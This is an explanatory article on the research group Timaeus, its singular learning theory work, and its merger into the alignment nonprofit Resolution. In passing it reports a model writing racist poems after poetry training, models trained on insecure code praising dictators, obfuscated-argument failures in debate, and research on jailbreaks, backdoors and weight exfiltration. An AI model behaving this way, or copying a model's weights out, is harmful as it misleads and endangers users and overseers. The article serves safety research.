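Timaeus regarded research and outreach as its two main activities. The founders argued in their announcement that AI safety had too few senior researchers and mentors, and that SLT could attract established mathematicians, physicists and biologists because it was close to their own subjects. They recognised that outreach might also speed up AI capabilities. But they argued that scientists would turn to alignment anyway as the risks became more visible, so what mattered was when they started and what they worked on.

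They also promised to have arrangements for handling this risk in place by the end of the first round of research. The February 2024 report does not mention any.

The team held its first event, a four-day workshop on SLT, with collaborators at the University of Amsterdam in September 2023, before Timaeus formally existed. A seven-day conference in Oxford followed, with academics from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan. Senior researchers stayed two more days to hear about long-term open problems. Members of the team also gave talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. In August 2025, Timaeus, PIBBSS and Simplex held a five-day conference in Berkeley called ODYSSEY. It covered theoretical AI alignment as a whole, a much broader subject than SLT.

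Timaeus released `devinterp`, a Python package with documentation and introductory notebooks, for people who wanted to try the methods. It includes a sampler, so newcomers can estimate an LLC without writing their own.

### The verdict of February 2024

In July 2023 the founders gave themselves six months to find out whether developmental interpretability was viable. They reported their answer in February, addressing two uncertainties. One was whether SLT was useful for real networks at all. The team pointed to accurate LLC estimates in deep linear networks and thought there was a good chance of extending the method to much larger nonlinear models.

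The other was whether structure forms in phase transitions. By then the team was writing about developmental stages, which can be slow. Timaeus expected enough of the important structure to form in such stages to make developmental interpretability "a viable perspective", though it did not predict that all structure would form this way.

The evidence came from the toy model of superposition and two small transformers. It was a good reason to continue the research, but it left the question from July 2023 mostly unanswered.

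The report also mentions a technique that could serve the founders' safety aim more directly. Trajectory PCA, or "essential dynamics", identifies the main directions in which a model's outputs change over training. In small language models it had revealed new behaviours that nobody had tested for. Timaeus thought that, together with LLC estimates, it might eventually let researchers find a model's capabilities automatically, without first guessing what they were.

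### Goals with dates

Having passed its own test, Timaeus set further goals in February 2024 and again in early 2025. The record is mixed.

| Stated | Goal | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Analyse GPT-2 by the end of the year | The team's review of 2024 reports work on larger models but does not mention GPT-2 |
| February 2024 | Have some idea by mid-year whether automated circuit discovery is feasible | The review gives no verdict and expects new techniques in 2025 |
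| February 2024 | Outline two new research programmes in the coming months | The review uses neither programme's name, though it takes up related questions |
| Early 2025 | Apply SLT methods to tens of billions of parameters, possibly hundreds | In June 2026 the team's leaders described applications at "billion-parameter scale" |
| Early 2025 | Complete two projects with the UK AI Security Institute by April | The two groups later joined forces, but their launch announcement mentions neither project |
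| Early 2025 | Complete follow-up work on susceptibilities at about the same time | A paper on susceptibilities appeared in 2025 |

In February, Timaeus had aimed to analyse GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with the tools of developmental interpretability. The largest version of GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion parameters. Timaeus later exceeded that size, reporting LLC estimates for models with billions of parameters. Such estimates are only part of the analysis it had planned, because they do not show which structures formed or when.

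Timaeus expected to put most of its effort into developmental interpretability through 2024. The most ambitious form of this work was automated circuit discovery, in which a program would find where a circuit is, what it does and how it connects to others. The study of single attention heads led the team to a circuit they had not known about, but people had to interpret the measurements. Hoogland later presented an SLT version of ablation (removing a component to see what changes) for finding circuits.

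#### Two research programmes beyond development

Timaeus planned to study structural generalisation, meaning how a model's predictions change when its inputs no longer resemble its training data, and which internal structures are involved. For example, if a model trained on news articles had to summarise medical notes, researchers would want to know which of its circuits still worked and which misled it. SLT's formula for generalisation assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training data, so Timaeus expected to need new theory. It hoped the research would lead to better tools for mechanistic anomaly detection, a method for identifying when a model reaches an answer by an unusual internal route.

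Research on the geometry of program synthesis concerned inductive bias, a learner's tendency to choose some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Timaeus expected this research to help explain goal-directedness and power-seeking. For instance, if training favours programs that pursue goals, a theory of inductive bias might explain why.

Timaeus described both as research programmes that would take several years, so their absence by name from a review one year later does not mean they failed. Work on their subjects also continued. The work on susceptibilities addresses a question close to the one behind structural generalisation. For 2025 Timaeus also planned theoretical papers on smooth Turing machines, idealised computers with a loss landscape of their own. In the most ambitious case, it expected to read program features such as loops, variables and error correction directly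 from the geometry of that landscape.

In 2023, developmental interpretability was Timaeus's main reason for using SLT. In the review, Timaeus wrote that development was still central to its research, but noted in passing that one can use SLT for interpretability without studying development. A susceptibility, for example, can describe a single finished model. Its plan for 2025 was to read structure from models, write structure into them through the training data, and apply SLT to the safety of current systems.

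#### The projects with the UK institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. The two projects Timaeus planned with it belonged to the third part of the plan.

In the "singular psychometrics" project, researchers asked whether SLT could distinguish a model that has memorised the answers to a test from one that has learned the skill. Both models might score 80 per cent on a set of algebra problems, but only the one that had learned the skill would do well on new problems. It is reasonable to use the LLC to investigate this, because the two models have stored different things. But a low LLC would not be enough to identify the model with the skill, since memorising was the simpler solution in the regression experiments with few tasks.

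The other project concerned weight exfiltration, in which someone copies a model's parameters out of the developer's computers without permission. A model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, and copying it at one megabyte a second would take more than two days. A thief who could compress the model to a tenth of its size without ruining it would need less than six hours. Developers who want to limit outgoing traffic therefore need to know how far anyone could compress the model. The researchers hoped to use SLT to find a theoretical limit on this compression.

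Timaeus also wanted to predict how vulnerable a model is to jailbreaks (prompts that get round its safety training), malicious fine-tuning and hidden backdoors. It aimed to demonstrate safety improvements for current frontier models within six to 12 months.

The available evidence suggests slower progress towards the goal of reaching tens of billions of parameters. The largest model in the 2026 spectroscopy study had 1.4 billion. In July 2026 Timaeus was still uploading models to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and the names of recent uploads refer to versions with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The names also suggest experiments in reinforcement learning, which the team had identified as a challenge for its approach to data. The use of small models does not prove that the methods fail on larger ones, because small models are a sensible choice for experiments that require many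 training runs.

### Sequent, then Resolution

On 10 June 2026, people from Timaeus and AISI's Alignment Team launched a nonprofit called Sequent with seven founding members. Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus, and the first three had signed the 2023 post that proposed developmental interpretability. Geoffrey Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau came from AISI, where Irving was chief scientist. Irving had earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind on training models with human feedback. The Alignment Team had also run the Alignment Project, a fund for outside research. When AISI announced the fund's first 60 grants, it said total support was £27 million.

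Two weeks after the launch, Irving announced in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that the organisation was changing its name to Resolution, because a former colleague had founded a formal verification company called Sequent about a month before his own organisation was founded. The new name refers to a method of generating proofs in logic and to the resolution of singularities in algebraic geometry, which is the change of coordinates that Hironaka's theorem guarantees and Watanabe's theory depends on.

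### Confidence before training

Resolution plans for the possibility that someone will develop artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within the next few years. Its founders believe that AI companies' experimental methods are unlikely to provide confidence, before training begins, that things will go well. Ideally, they would have proof that a system is safe before anyone builds it, but they expect to fall well short of that. They aim instead for better reasons to believe that a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well on large, long tasks in the real world.

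In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Irving gave an example of trained behaviour failing to generalise. At DeepMind, his team had trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. After they trained it on some poetry, it still avoided racism when answering questions but would readily write horribly racist poems. The interviewer suggested that more capable models would generalise better. Irving thought they might, but did not want safety to depend on it. In his view, a similar shift may occur when models pass human ability, and nobody has data from beyond that point.

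The founders consider two kinds of reason for confidence. The first is a better scientific understanding of deep learning, which Timaeus works towards. If researchers could use a model's training data and learning process to rule out certain outcomes, some alignment problems would go away. The second is an asymptotic guarantee, a theorem that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level if parameters such as training time and the amount of data are large enough. Such theorems exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution plans to prove them under assumptions about training, rather than for neural networks, and then bring actual practice as close to those assumptions as it can.

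SLT researchers already do something similar when they use theorems about the posterior as a guide to SGD. But a safety guarantee has to meet a higher standard than a research guide, and nobody knows how much the guarantee would weaken when training departs from the theorem's assumptions.

#### A portfolio of bets

Resolution's founders do not know of any single approach that is highly likely to succeed, so they want to pursue several at once. With six independent approaches, each with a 15 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 62 per cent. But the approaches aren't fully independent, because all six could fail together if superintelligence arrives before any of the work is finished or if automated research turns out to be unreliable.

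The founders also hope that partial success in one area will fill gaps in another. They argue that this requires people to work in the same organisation, because groups that share ideas only every six months would have time for very few exchanges in the next few years. To keep some of the advantages of small teams, Resolution gives a handful of research directors substantial control over their own direction, culture and hiring. The directors report to Irving.

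### The place of SLT

In 2023 the founders of developmental interpretability hoped that a list of transitions would explain a finished network. Resolution's launch post does not use the name "developmental interpretability". It lists five areas: learning theory, scalable oversight, heuristic arguments, game theory and personas. SLT appears under learning theory, alongside other theories of deep learning.

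The founders still give SLT an important but limited role. They write that it might identify the "knobs", meaning when to intervene in training to have the most influence on a model's behaviour. Neither SLT nor patterning can determine how to set them, because that depends on what the behaviour should be.

Resolution looks to scalable oversight for the settings. Scalable oversight is a group of methods in which AI systems help to supervise AI systems that people can no longer check by themselves. In one such method, debate, two models argue over an answer and a judge picks the winner, in the hope that telling the truth is the best way to win.

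Irving told 80,000 Hours about a failure in an early test of debate. Beth Barnes, whom he had hired at OpenAI, ran experiments in which people debated the answers to physics problems before a judge who had not seen the problem. Some debaters won with long, plausible arguments that contained a mistake. Their honest opponents suspected the mistake but could not find it, so the other side could challenge them to point it out. Researchers call such arguments obfuscated, and Irving said that there is still no good solution.

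Learning theory might help here, because whether a model in a debate comes to rely on such arguments depends partly on which habits of reasoning training tends to produce. Resolution also wants to know which equilibria training can reach in a debate. In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Honesty could be an equilibrium, but that doesn't help if training never reaches it.

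SLT is better suited to some of these problems than to others. Reachability depends on the path SGD takes, so Resolution would need a link between SGD and Bayesian learning that researchers have not yet established. In a debate, each model's opponent changes as it learns, so the loss landscape keeps changing too.

The work on personas may be closer to the original idea of studying development. A persona is a set of traits that tend to occur together in a model's behaviour. Irving gives the example of experiments in which models trained on insecure code also began to express admiration for dictators. Models pick up such associations from human writing early in training. Irving wants to know how the associations form, which kinds of later training preserve or break them, and what they turn into as a model becomes more capable than people. A study that answered those questions from checkpoints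 would count as developmental interpretability in the broad sense, whether or not it used SLT.

Resolution's research areas are still changing. In the interview, Irving listed the initial areas as learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, personas, agent foundations and philosophy. By early September, Resolution had a team for agent foundations, which tries to develop a general theory of minds and goals. The team's first five members come from a tradition that developed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has little to do with how particular networks train. So although SLT remains a founding part of Resolution, the organisation no longer depends on it.

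### Reliance on automated research

Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automation. Its founders think the time is right because coding agents have been good enough to run experiments since late 2025, and because AI systems made real progress in mathematics in 2026, including a disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture.

Irving argues that theory is especially suited to automation because a proof can serve as a check on the work. A computer can verify a formal proof line by line, whereas an experiment may give a misleading result for many reasons. Combining theory with experiments would give researchers two separate ways to filter out false progress.

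The founders caution that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that current models lack the judgement of the best human researchers. They also note that their theories will describe toy versions of the problem, so even a formal proof will need testing. For example, an AI system might prove many correct theorems about posteriors without helping to explain what SGD does.

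Automating experiments raises a comparable problem. AI agents could save researchers a lot of work by estimating LLCs at thousands of checkpoints, trying different sampler settings and looking for matching changes in structure. But the true LLCs of large language models are unknown, so more measurements would reduce random error without correcting systematic error.

Pfau had published a post about such difficulties, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, in May 2026. Resolution's founders cite the paper behind it when they explain that automation might not work in time, even if the AI systems involved are not trying to deceive anyone, because mistakes may be very hard to catch in work that depends on judgement. Automation is still the organisation's central method, and it plans to study how automation could fail while trying to make it work.

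### The grant and what became of Timaeus

At launch, Resolution hoped to raise between $100 million and $150 million, and to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. In July 2026 it announced $160 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Alexander Berger, the funder's chief executive, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment*, 2026).

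According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base grant, and the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and on how much computing the work needs. The base grant includes a small sum for Resolution to pass on to other groups. The base grant alone is more than 40 times what Timaeus had for 2025, though it presumably covers more than a year. Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation.

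The founders chose to stay outside the AI companies because they believe safety research there has narrowed to too few approaches. They also want to be free to raise the alarm because, in their words, "we might need to yell". For now they depend on a single donor, Coefficient Giving, but they want to raise larger sums from several sources later.

Working outside the companies is a particular disadvantage for developmental interpretability, because it needs checkpoints and companies rarely share those of their most advanced models. Resolution's founders acknowledge that joining a company would have given them access to models and a view of how training proceeds. They also say they will not do large training runs. Unless they reach agreements with the companies, they will have to study development in models they can train themselves, or in open ones such as Pythia, whose makers have released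 checkpoints.

Timaeus became part of the new organisation. The launch post described researchers from the two groups joining forces. Work under the Timaeus name continued for at least some weeks after the launch, as the July uploads to Hugging Face show. In August, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* passed on a notice that Resolution was looking for a chief operating officer. According to the notice, Resolution had merged with Timaeus and was approaching 30 staff.

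### Support and reservations

Early reactions were mostly favourable. In *Import AI 461*, Jack Clark (2026) welcomed the plan and agreed that alignment needs better methods before AI systems begin to build their own successors. He also valued Resolution's freedom to criticise the leading companies, even though he co-founded one of them, Anthropic. He did not assess whether any of the bets was likely to work.

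One commenter on Resolution's *Sequent scale and automation*, the LessWrong version of the launch post, called the agenda "genuinely promising" and suggested adding research on what a powerful AI should be aligned to. This bears on the problem of settings, because scalable oversight can help people judge whether a model is doing what they want, but they still have to decide what that is.

The founders said Resolution might harm the rest of the field. Experienced alignment researchers are scarce, and a large organisation that pays well could take them from smaller groups. Resolution did not initially plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentoring, and its founders admitted that this might leave those people with fewer opportunities. This was a considerable change from Timaeus, which had spent much of its effort on bringing newcomers into the field. The agent foundations team does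 plan to take on interns and junior researchers later.

In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen writes that the team's work, and in his opinion most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon. He generally gives higher priority to delaying or stopping the race to build it. Irving, who shares part of this view, told 80,000 Hours that the right time to slow down was now, or some time ago, and that he thought superintelligence was most likely two to three years away.

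If Gillen is right about timing, the objection applies to SLT as well. Timaeus took more than two years to get from its first results on a toy model to its first attempts at patterning, which used very small networks. Resolution replies that automation will speed up such work, but Gillen worried that research on automating alignment might also improve AI capabilities and so leave less time. His best guess is that Resolution will make good use of existing systems without improving them in general, but he does not want his team's arrival to count as an endorsement of everything else the organisation does. Resolution plans to publish its research openly and quickly by default, after reviewing whether it could also be used for harm.
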